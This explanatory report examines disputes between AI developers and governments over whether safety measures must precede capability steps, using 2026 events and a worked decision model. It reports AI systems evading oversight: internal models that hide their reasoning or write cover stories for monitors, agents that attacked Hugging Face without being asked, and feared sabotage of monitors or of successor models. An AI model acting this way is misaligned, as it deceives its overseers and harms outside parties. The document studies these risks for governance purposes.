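# Safety first or capability first: how AI developers and governments with shared goals dispute the order of steps, and how such disputes can be settled

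## What is in dispute, and between whom

In a sequencing dispute, partners who share a goal disagree about whether a safety measure must come before a capability step or may follow it. In artificial intelligence (AI), a capability step means training a stronger model, using it inside the company, using it to build its successor, or releasing it. These disputes arise between and within the companies that train the most capable models, and between governments.

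Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are building a model together that they hope will find new antibiotics, and both want it to stay under human control. Their newest version writes down much less of its reasoning than the last one did. The software that monitors this reasoning for trouble now misses one in three of the violations that engineers plant to test it, up from one in twenty. Both companies want to fix the monitor and use the model, but they disagree about the order. Alder wants a working monitor before any employee uses the model. Birch wants to start using the model now and repair the monitor along the way, partly because it thinks the model would be better at the repair than any of the engineers.

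Real developers describe much the same problem. In a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the monitor. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares Alder's position and wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone.

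Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, thinks that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He uses this point to argue for slowing down now, but Birch can use it too. If some safety research needs a strong model to work on, then some capability has to come first, and the partners are left arguing about how much. Pachocki grants that AI will probably help with monitoring and alignment work, but doubts that it will help fast enough.

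### Two disputes that look similar

A sequencing dispute differs from similar disputes in that both sides would take the step as soon as the safeguard was ready, and both would still want the safeguard if the step had already been taken. This is true of Alder and Birch.

Some critics dispute whether to build the technology at all, rather than the order of steps. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He writes that slowing to 50 does not remove the danger and that the driver has to stop. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed in the United States Congress prison terms of 20 years for developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

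In practice people cross this line, sometimes without noticing. Mills found staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who think researchers can solve the problem of controlling the newest models, and others who are unconvinced and want the companies to stop training new ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A demand for a safeguard that nobody knows how to build is in effect a ban. Similarly, a promise to add the safeguard later, with no date, may turn out to be a decision to do without it.

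In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi fairly complains that Amodei has not said whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Without an answer, readers cannot tell how much Amodei objects to pausing at all and how much he objects to pausing while others continue.

A race between enemies differs from a sequencing dispute because the parties share no goal. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, describes a basic arms race, in which each side has a reason to keep building weapons whatever the other does. He argues that AI need not follow this logic, because two rivals who both fear losing control of AI may each prefer to go slowly if the other does too. But he notes that an actor who thinks the danger is unreal will rush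 ahead regardless, and would not even want an agreement under which everyone slowed. Whether rivals can have a sequencing dispute therefore depends more on their beliefs about the danger than on how fiercely they compete.

### Five points in a model's life

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its partners can dispute the order of steps at five points: the start of training, use inside the company, use in building the next model, release, and release of the most dangerous features.

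Two concerns can justify safety work before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from very large amounts of data. One is security. Training produces the model's weights, the files that hold what it has learned, and according to Teknófilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad*, anyone who obtained a copy could run the model on other machines, outside the developer's control. The other is alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, which the training data and rewards help to shape. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave both reasons for moving the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Smaller internal experiments continued in the meantime, so anyone who calls for safeguards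 "before training" needs to specify which training they mean.

Inside the company, employees may let a new model write code and act on internal systems long before any customer sees it. At this stage, the safeguards with the strongest claim are monitoring and repairing the company's own defences. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The figure does not separate serious issues from minor ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An agreement that covers only release would leave the dispute between Alder and Birch unresolved.

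Using a model to build the next one deserves separate treatment because it can lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build stronger models that then do the same. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei distinguishes AI that assists human developers from full self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human taking part. On 30 November he wrote that models could not yet do the latter but might be able to soon. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raises the concern that a capable enough model could sabotage the research or align the next model to itself. Given that risk, it seems urgent to test the model's alignment before it works on its successor, and to have time to study it. Anthropic's new waiting period bars its researchers, for a fixed time after a model is trained, from using it to improve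 the capabilities of later models. They may use it for safety work during that time once the company judges it safe for internal use.

Outside testing and law constrain release more than any other step. Amodei proposes legislation under which government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use. Mills reports that some people inside the companies would go further and keep future frontier models for internal use only.

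A developer can also release a model but limit its most dangerous features, such as skill at breaking into computers, to a few vetted users. Mills describes a related idea, in which companies keep their strongest models in-house and give outsiders access through products for fields such as science and mathematics. The competing safeguards at this stage are those against misuse: filters that block dangerous requests, checks on customers' identities, and tests of whether either can be evaded.

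These points do not always come in the same order. The AI Futures Project suggests a rule under which developers could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would then probably get a model before the developer's own researchers could use it to build the next one.

Safety measures also compete with one another, because testing, securing the weights, monitoring and alignment work need many of the same people and computers. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to safety work, according to Rojas, and each can work on only one measure at a time. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists Amodei's priorities for the extra time as better operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a model. Pachocki expects today's alignment audits to get worse as models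 learn to recognise a test, which is a reason to put monitoring ahead of testing. Outside audits need people whom the company will admit and others will believe. Legislation usually takes longest, so a partner who wants it before the next training run is asking for a much longer wait than one who wants the weights secured first. A "safety first" position is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure should come before which step.

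### Pausing and pacing

A pause temporarily stops all AI work of a stated kind. Pacing slows capability steps, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei uses "pacing" in this sense, and so does OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that it does not mean stopping, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. People who ask for pacing may therefore still expect progress that is very fast by any earlier standard.

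People use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability appear within a jurisdiction, and it lists a temporary mandatory pause as one way to do it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026, which was a pause, though Altman's stated policy is pacing. The difference matters when partners try to write an agreement, because it is clear what counts as stopping a training run, but judging whether a developer has slowed down enough requires a measure of speed and a guess at how fast it would otherwise have gone. For example, when Häggström looked again at Amodei's plan and read the concrete offer, he raised his estimate of the proposed speed from 50 km/h to 85 km/h.

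### Kinds of coalition

In this report, a coalition is a set of actors who share a goal and need each other's cooperation to reach it, whether or not they also compete. Kinds of coalition differ considerably in what a partner can do when it loses the argument.

A company and its investors both want it to prosper and avoid a disaster, but a delay costs investors money now. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and included existential risks to humanity among the risk factors in its prospectus. Investors who dislike a delay can sell, but the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay in his essay. One morning's price is poor evidence of what shareholders will tolerate. OpenAI put off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts.

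Management and staff are also partners. Staff can resign or speak to reporters, and some have. Mills's sources fear that executives will choose profits over safety. Staff can also organise, and more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter argues that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026).

Competing companies have less influence over one another. OpenAI complains that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Companies also disagree about who should take part in setting limits. The Los Angeles Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful developers in one country would be agreeing on limits for everybody.

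That objection also applies to allied governments. They may share security aims and political values, but an ally with no frontier developer bears the risk of a hasty step without any say in its timing. Rival governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, may share little beyond a common danger. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about regulation within one country and more pessimistic about restraint between countries, since a government can impose an order of steps on companies that cannot agree on one, but no body plays that role between states.

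How much a developer or country loses by waiting depends on its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next. Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are only a few months apart, and that American models are usually no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up half of a company's lead over its nearest American rival, but a quarter or less of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. Carlsmith calls using up time this way "burning a lead". A developer can do it without anyone's consent, but only for as long as the lead lasts.

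### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, made unrequested attacks on outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The employees' letter appeared the same month. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. OpenAI also reports a steep acceleration in 2026 but credits it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, so it remains uncertain how much AI is speeding up its own development across the industry. By 30 November the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called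 for common limits on capability steps, and Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run to January 2027. Amodei said the company would wait longer if its safety work was not far enough along by then.

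## How the disputes have arisen among AI companies

### Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI, 2020 to 2021

The people who now run OpenAI and Anthropic used to be colleagues. According to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 with a few others and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Almost the only evidence of why they left is what they have said since.

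Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research and had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. He and the company's leadership both wanted to build larger models. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied the common story that his group left because it disliked OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, or disliked selling AI at all. He said they disagreed over how to do these things, and he thought it unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. OpenAI announced the departure in December 2020 without mentioning a dispute, and said the new project would probably do more research and less product development. This evidence suggests the dispute was only partly about the order of steps. Amodei's group seems to have doubted that the leadership would take each step carefully enough, rather than objecting to a particular step.

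One side left, so nobody ruled on the disagreement. There were now two companies with much the same aim and nobody in charge of both. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. So Anthropic ended its wait because rivals had released comparable models, not because it had finished a safeguard.

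Amodei has since given a theory, which he calls the "Race to the Top", of what a separate, careful company can achieve. If the company succeeds commercially, others come under pressure to copy its safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then take much more interest in it, though he is the only source for this effect. He admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi agrees about the acceleration and objects that Anthropic draws others into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which is not worth it if even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate.

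### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2022 to 2023

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and, according to press reports, about $10 billion more in January 2023. Microsoft could also build OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could release a new model to the public. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for serious risks before release.

In June 2024 Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo had heard that in 2022, without the safety board's approval, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that ran on OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft first denied that the test used GPT-4 but later confirmed the claim to Roose. Other details rest on unnamed sources. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's directors learned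 of the missing approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, after a six-hour meeting in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it.

Microsoft opened the new Bing to the public on 7 February 2023, hoping to take search traffic from Google. Tom Dotan and Deepa Seetharaman of The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against integrating the model so quickly, because it needed more training and might give unhinged answers. Within days of the launch, the chatbot was threatening some users and declaring its love to Kevin Roose of The New York Times, and Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name on 14 March, after what it described as six months of work to make the model safer. Microsoft disclosed the same day that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4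 since its launch.

Bing's users therefore had a version of the model five weeks before its developer released it. OpenAI wanted to train the model more before Microsoft launched it, but Microsoft had both the model and a product to put it in, so it could decide to launch first. OpenAI had not always favored waiting, though. Its release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had started the rush that Microsoft was now joining.

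### OpenAI's board and its safety team, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI's directors sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, and their duty was to its mission rather than to investors. One director, Helen Toner, worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In October 2023, she published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, a paper about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say. One way is to send a costly signal, which is an action that an insincere actor would lose too much by taking. *Decoding Intentions* gives Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 as an example, and contrasts it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off elsewhere.

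The New York Times reported that Altman complained to Toner that the paper could harm OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating the company, and that she defended the paper as academic work. Toner has since said he then tried to remove her from the board. On 17 November 2023, she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

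The evidence is mixed on whether this was a fight between safety and speed, as many people believed. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found a breakdown in trust, and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the dismissal. Toner said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts can both be true, because directors who cannot trust what they are told about safeguards cannot tell whether a safeguard is in place before a release, even if they do not object to the release itself.

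The other dispute of this period was more plainly about priorities. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Unnamed sources told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20%.

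The promise did not require OpenAI to delay training or releasing models if the alignment team didn't get its share of computing power, so the team had to compete for it with products that had customers and launch dates. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

### The staff letter, a resignation and an essay, July to September 2026

Employees also started the next dispute. In their open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked for a way to gain time, which no single employer could have provided for longer than its lead over competitors lasted. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but added that the developers had no formal agreement to do the same.

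In early September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned. He accused both companies of rushing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives, according to UA.News' explainer *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It is unclear how much his staff influenced his decision to write it, but he took the title phrase from the letter and linked to it.

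Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: the acceleration since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He showed no calculation for this judgement. He wanted perhaps an extra year or two for alignment work before models reached critical abilities.

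Anthropic immediately committed to the first of his three steps, embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. The other two steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments, and Anthropic can take neither alone. He wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order, but he put the evaluators first because without them nobody could verify a promise to slow down.

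### How other leaders answered

Altman agreed within hours. He promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026), he also promised that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI. He welcomed a federal framework for safety standards, but nothing he told the Los Angeles Times made OpenAI's own safety work depend on one, and he said publicly that the company need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. He also accepted that safeguards would slow AI progress. Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

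Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". This was consistent with his support in 2023 for a call for a six-month halt. But he doubts that government officials understand the technology well enough to decide whether to release a model. In an interview that summer, he proposed giving competitors a week or two to test each other's new models, since rivals have a motive to find faults. Rivals also have a motive to exaggerate faults, which he did not address in the remarks that Boston 25 News quotes.

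Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. He prefers a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. He thinks the industry would probably have to fund it so that it could afford skilled staff and enough computing power for large tests.

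Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, accepted embedded evaluators and "deliberate pacing", but not leadership by a few developers. He wants other countries and fields represented, including universities. Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that he also wants the benefits of AI to spread faster. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of building AI safely but criticised Anthropic on a separate issue, arguing that it makes Claude harder to control by training it on ideas about its own possible consciousness and welfare.

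Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to coordinate. He thinks each developer already has the responsibility and the incentive to go only as fast as it can train safely, because it is liable for the harm its models do. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, went further and said that market forces made new laws unnecessary. He suggested that AI developers were playing up security problems because they planned to sell security products. Huang has his own financial interest, since Nvidia earns money when others build more and larger models.

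David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Donald Trump, asked why companies that wanted to slow down did not simply do it. He wrote that if they agreed not to build superintelligence only on condition that they got the regulations they preferred, it would look like blackmail. He was right that no law stopped them from waiting. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both since delayed work without getting the rules they asked for, which weakens the charge of blackmail. OpenAI paused training that same month. Senator John Cornyn also told developers that they were free to slow down, but he added that their competitors would not. Developers want a common rule for this reason, which Sacks did not address.

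Others objected to the people who would be in charge. Cohere's Aidan Gomez called the plan a cartel. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley said the evaluators could not be anyone the companies knew. His objection was aimed at METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that Amodei had named and that critics consider too close to Anthropic. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thought a handful of developers working in private would not solve AI safety. He did not endorse Amodei's plan, although he had more reason than most to complain about OpenAI's safeguards.

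### The statements of 30 November

Altman and Amodei did not agree on everything. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that in November, Altman and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned against handing control of society to AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted this, and complained that some chief executives, whom he did not name, repeat slogans about AI being a mere tool without changing their products. His critics could point to his remark in February 2026 that in some life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. This quarrel is about how much authority AI should eventually have, and two people could disagree about that while agreeing on every earlier step.

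On 24 November Mills reported, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted training to stop. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's pointed to its delayed training run. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson confirmed how many employees want training to stop. In September Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, had said under his own name that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", but he was quoting Amodei's essay with approval, so he is a poor example of an employee who disagrees with management.

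Six days later Amodei published his second essay. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, he wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule, confirming part of Mills's report. He also announced the pretraining delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay. Amodei set Anthropic's new waiting period at 14 days and asked Congress to impose a longer one on everybody.

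Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical about all of this. It argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that only Anthropic decides when it is ready. It adds that the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month". If so, the delay cannot have been a response to Mills's article. The post concedes that the prospectus also makes the delay more believable, since a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic held back a future model but still released its current products on time. The post notes that new Claude models came out on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading.

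A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and requiring proof of safeguards before each further level. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. It also said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and gave this as a reason for shared standards. As UA.News points out, the companies differ most over who would enforce the rules. Amodei wants Congress to give government the power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI's statement gives government no role and specifies no penalty for a company that breaks the limits.

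Other leaders' positions changed little. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control, and Suleyman said that there was "no path forward without regulation". Sacks now called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the makers of many small, specialised models cannot. Amodei answers that the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, though he leaves it to a regulator to set the threshold. At the beginning of December 2026, eleven weeks after the first essay, Ya Libnan reported that there was no new law and no real enforcement.

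### Recurring patterns, and cases that do not fit

Microsoft's haste with Bing is the clearest example of an investor wanting the product before the safeguard. But Microsoft also had a search engine to promote, and an ordinary shareholder could not have launched the model early. By 2026 its chief executive was publicly supporting deliberate pacing. Investors may even gain from a slower race. UA.News cites Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that each new model costs so much more than the last that investors can see a path to profit more easily if developers slow down. The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the second essay does not establish that investors welcomed the delay, since, as Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the shares that day whatever they thought of it.

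Staff have more often wanted the safeguard first, and those who lost the argument have tended to leave, as Amodei, Leike and Coxon did. Amodei's departure gave OpenAI a strong competitor, which Leike, one of OpenAI's leading safety researchers, later joined. Six years after Amodei left, a departing researcher found his caution as a manager inadequate, though his views had probably changed less than his role.

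In OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, however, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive, Sam Altman, against directors who included the most safety-minded people in the company. Money may have influenced them, since the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return. Staff who sign a letter calling for caution may therefore not support an actual interruption to their work, particularly if it seems to threaten their company's survival.

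Critics such as Sacks and Gomez see a conflict between leaders and followers, in which the leading companies want rules that keep everyone else behind. Meta's refusal and Gomez's own fit this view, but Google fits it only partly. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that recent releases have helped Google catch up with its rivals, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis as head of DeepMind in August, calls being at the frontier "priority zero". His interview appeared at the same time as an appeal for human control by Hassabis, now chairman, who wants the field to slow down.

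Anthropic's decision in 2022 is also hard for the critics to explain. It was a small newcomer with a model that might have made it well known, yet it waited to release the model while OpenAI took the market. Zuckerberg's position is even harder to classify. He agrees that a developer should go no faster than it can train its models safely, which is much the same view of the order of steps as Amodei's, but he rejects having to agree on the pace with anyone else.

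## Finding out what the partners disagree about

Partners who want the same outcome and fear the same disaster can still disagree about which step should come first, because they expect different things to happen during a delay. One may think six months of safety work would remove most of the danger. Another may think it would remove very little, or that a less careful developer would use the time to catch up. If they argue about who cares more about safety, they will probably never discuss the predictions they disagree about.

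### An illustration with numbers

The following model is an illustration made for this text, with numbers chosen to make the example work. A coalition can take a capability step now or wait a little longer. A disaster would destroy everything the step could bring, and without one the coalition gets the full benefit. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile when

k(p0 − pmin) > d(1 − p0) + h(q − p0)

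| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p0 | Risk of disaster if the coalition proceeds now | 0.10 |
| pmin | Lowest risk that safety work can reach | 0.02 |
| k | Share of the gap between p0 and pmin that safety work closes in a month | 0.05 |
| d | Share of the benefits that a month's delay loses | 0.002 |
| h | Chance in any month that an outsider takes the step first | 0.02 |
| q | Risk of disaster if the outsider takes it | 0.20 |

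The left side is the gain from waiting a month. Safety work can remove at most 8 percentage points of risk, and a month of it removes 5% of that amount, or 0.0040. The right side is the loss from waiting. A month's delay loses 0.2% of benefits that the coalition had a 90% chance of enjoying, or 0.0018. There is also a 2% chance that the outsider goes first, which would make the risk 20% instead of 10% and so adds 0.0020 to the loss. The total loss is 0.0038, slightly less than the gain, so the coalition should wait.

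Suppose Alder, the company that wanted a working monitor first, accepts all these figures. Birch accepts all of them except the monthly chance of being overtaken, which it puts at 4%. For Birch, the loss from waiting is then 0.0058, and it wants to proceed. Alternatively, suppose Birch agrees with Alder about that chance but thinks safety work closes only 2% of the gap each month. The gain from waiting falls to 0.0016, and Birch again wants to proceed. In both cases, Birch values the benefits and fears the disaster as much as Alder does.

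Suppose that every outsider agrees to wait too, so that h is zero and a month's wait loses only 0.0018. If Birch objected because of the outsider, it now wants to wait, because the gain is still 0.0040. If it objected because safety work is slow, it still wants to proceed, because the gain is only 0.0016.

An agreement with outsiders would also make Alder willing to wait longer. As the risk falls, further safety work removes less of it, and eventually more delay does more harm than good. With Alder's original figures, this happens after about three weeks. If the outsiders wait too, it happens after about 15 months.

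These figures are close to the tipping point. Alder would switch sides if it put h above 2.2% or k below 4.75%, and nobody knows either number that precisely for a real model. The inequality is therefore a poor way to settle a dispute, though it is fairly good for finding out what the partners disagree about.

### Is the extra time useful?

Amodei argues that slowing down makes sense now, though it did not in 2023, because researchers could make better use of the time. He compares looking for alignment risks in the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes that the extra year or two he wants could greatly reduce the risk, but he does not say by how much, and there is no accepted way to measure the reduction.

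Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the job is much bigger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work.

Birch and Lifland both think safety work is slow, but Birch gave up on waiting while Lifland wants to wait longer, probably because he thinks the step is more dangerous. If the starting risk is 50% for both the coalition and the outsider, and safety work closes only 2% of the gap each month (these figures are also invented, and are not Lifland's), a month of waiting gains 0.0096 and loses 0.0010. With no outsider in the race, the coalition should wait about seven years. So people who think safety work is slow have a reason to hurry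 if they think the step is already fairly safe, but a reason to wait if they think it is very dangerous.

Partners can also disagree about how far the risk can be reduced. In his second essay, Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects the view that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that slowing down within the United States would be enough, and doubts that it would be.

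Partners can also disagree about which safety work has to come first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls for early preparation, but considers the objection that only alignment has to come before superintelligence. The argument is that a badly misaligned superintelligence would make other preparations pointless, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems for us.

This seems reasonable for problems that arise after superintelligence, but some arise well before it. Poor safeguards can allow damaging cyberattacks as soon as a model is good enough at breaking into computers. Amodei also wants to use some of the time for public deliberation about how society uses AI. A superintelligence could advise the public on that, but it could hardly decide for them.

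### Learning from the step itself

Birch's best argument is that researchers can learn some things only from the stronger model. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calls this a "safety windfall". Until the system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, but afterwards they can probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up safety work. Bostrom supposes that safety progress would then be very rapid for some weeks or months and fast for about a year, before returning to roughly its old rate for several years and finally becoming very slow.

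If he is right, a month of waiting soon after the model exists gains more than a month of waiting before it does. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. In some, building faster is better because it brings the windfall sooner. But the phases are assumptions, and someone who expects a dangerous model to cause harm while researchers are still studying it should not accept them.

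The windfall comes from having the model and doesn't require customers. People who favour early release also argue that the public will find faults and misuses that nobody inside the company would have thought of. This is plausible for misuse but less convincing for loss of control, since the attack on Hugging Face gave researchers plenty to study and came from agents that OpenAI was running itself. A limited release to a few users would teach some of the same lessons at lower risk.

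Alder and Birch could split their step in the same way. Birch may be right that the new model would repair the monitor better than the engineers could. Alder could let the model work only on that repair, on isolated computers. The model might still sabotage its own monitor, so the engineers would need to check the repair by some other means.

### A later jump

A pause might make the next jump in capability larger. If developers stop training models while chip makers keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms, whoever resumes can train a much stronger model than the last one. The unused capacity is called an overhang. Bostrom warns that the resulting jump could be riskier than steady progress, and that the world would have had no experience with the models in between. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) also lists a hardware overhang among the factors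 that could increase the risk from AI.

How much progress accumulates during a pause depends on what the pause covers. The ideal pause in *We're not ready* would leave much less to accumulate, because it would cover stronger models, the algorithmic advances that contribute to them, and the production of hardware for large training runs. It would end when developers knew how to go some way further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and another pause might follow shortly afterwards. According to the essay, it is plausible that this stopping and starting should go on for decades. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is far more modest, and the progress accumulated in that time is unlikely to produce a dangerous jump.

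A partner who expects an overhang can subtract the risk it adds from the monthly gain from waiting. Alder's margin for waiting was only 0.02 percentage points per month, so an overhang that added more risk than that each month would reverse its decision.

Bostrom describes another way a wait can backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have done more good. Partners who want to wait now should therefore be able to say what results they expect from it.

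### The outsider

Whether an outsider would overtake the coalition is a separate question from whether this would make a disaster more likely. Suppose Birch puts the monthly chance of being overtaken at 4%, but thinks the outsider is exactly as careful as the coalition. Being overtaken then adds no risk, so it drops out of the inequality and Birch should wait. If Birch still refuses, its real concern is probably its own market share or standing, which the inequality leaves out. This is a legitimate concern for a company, but the partners should discuss it separately.

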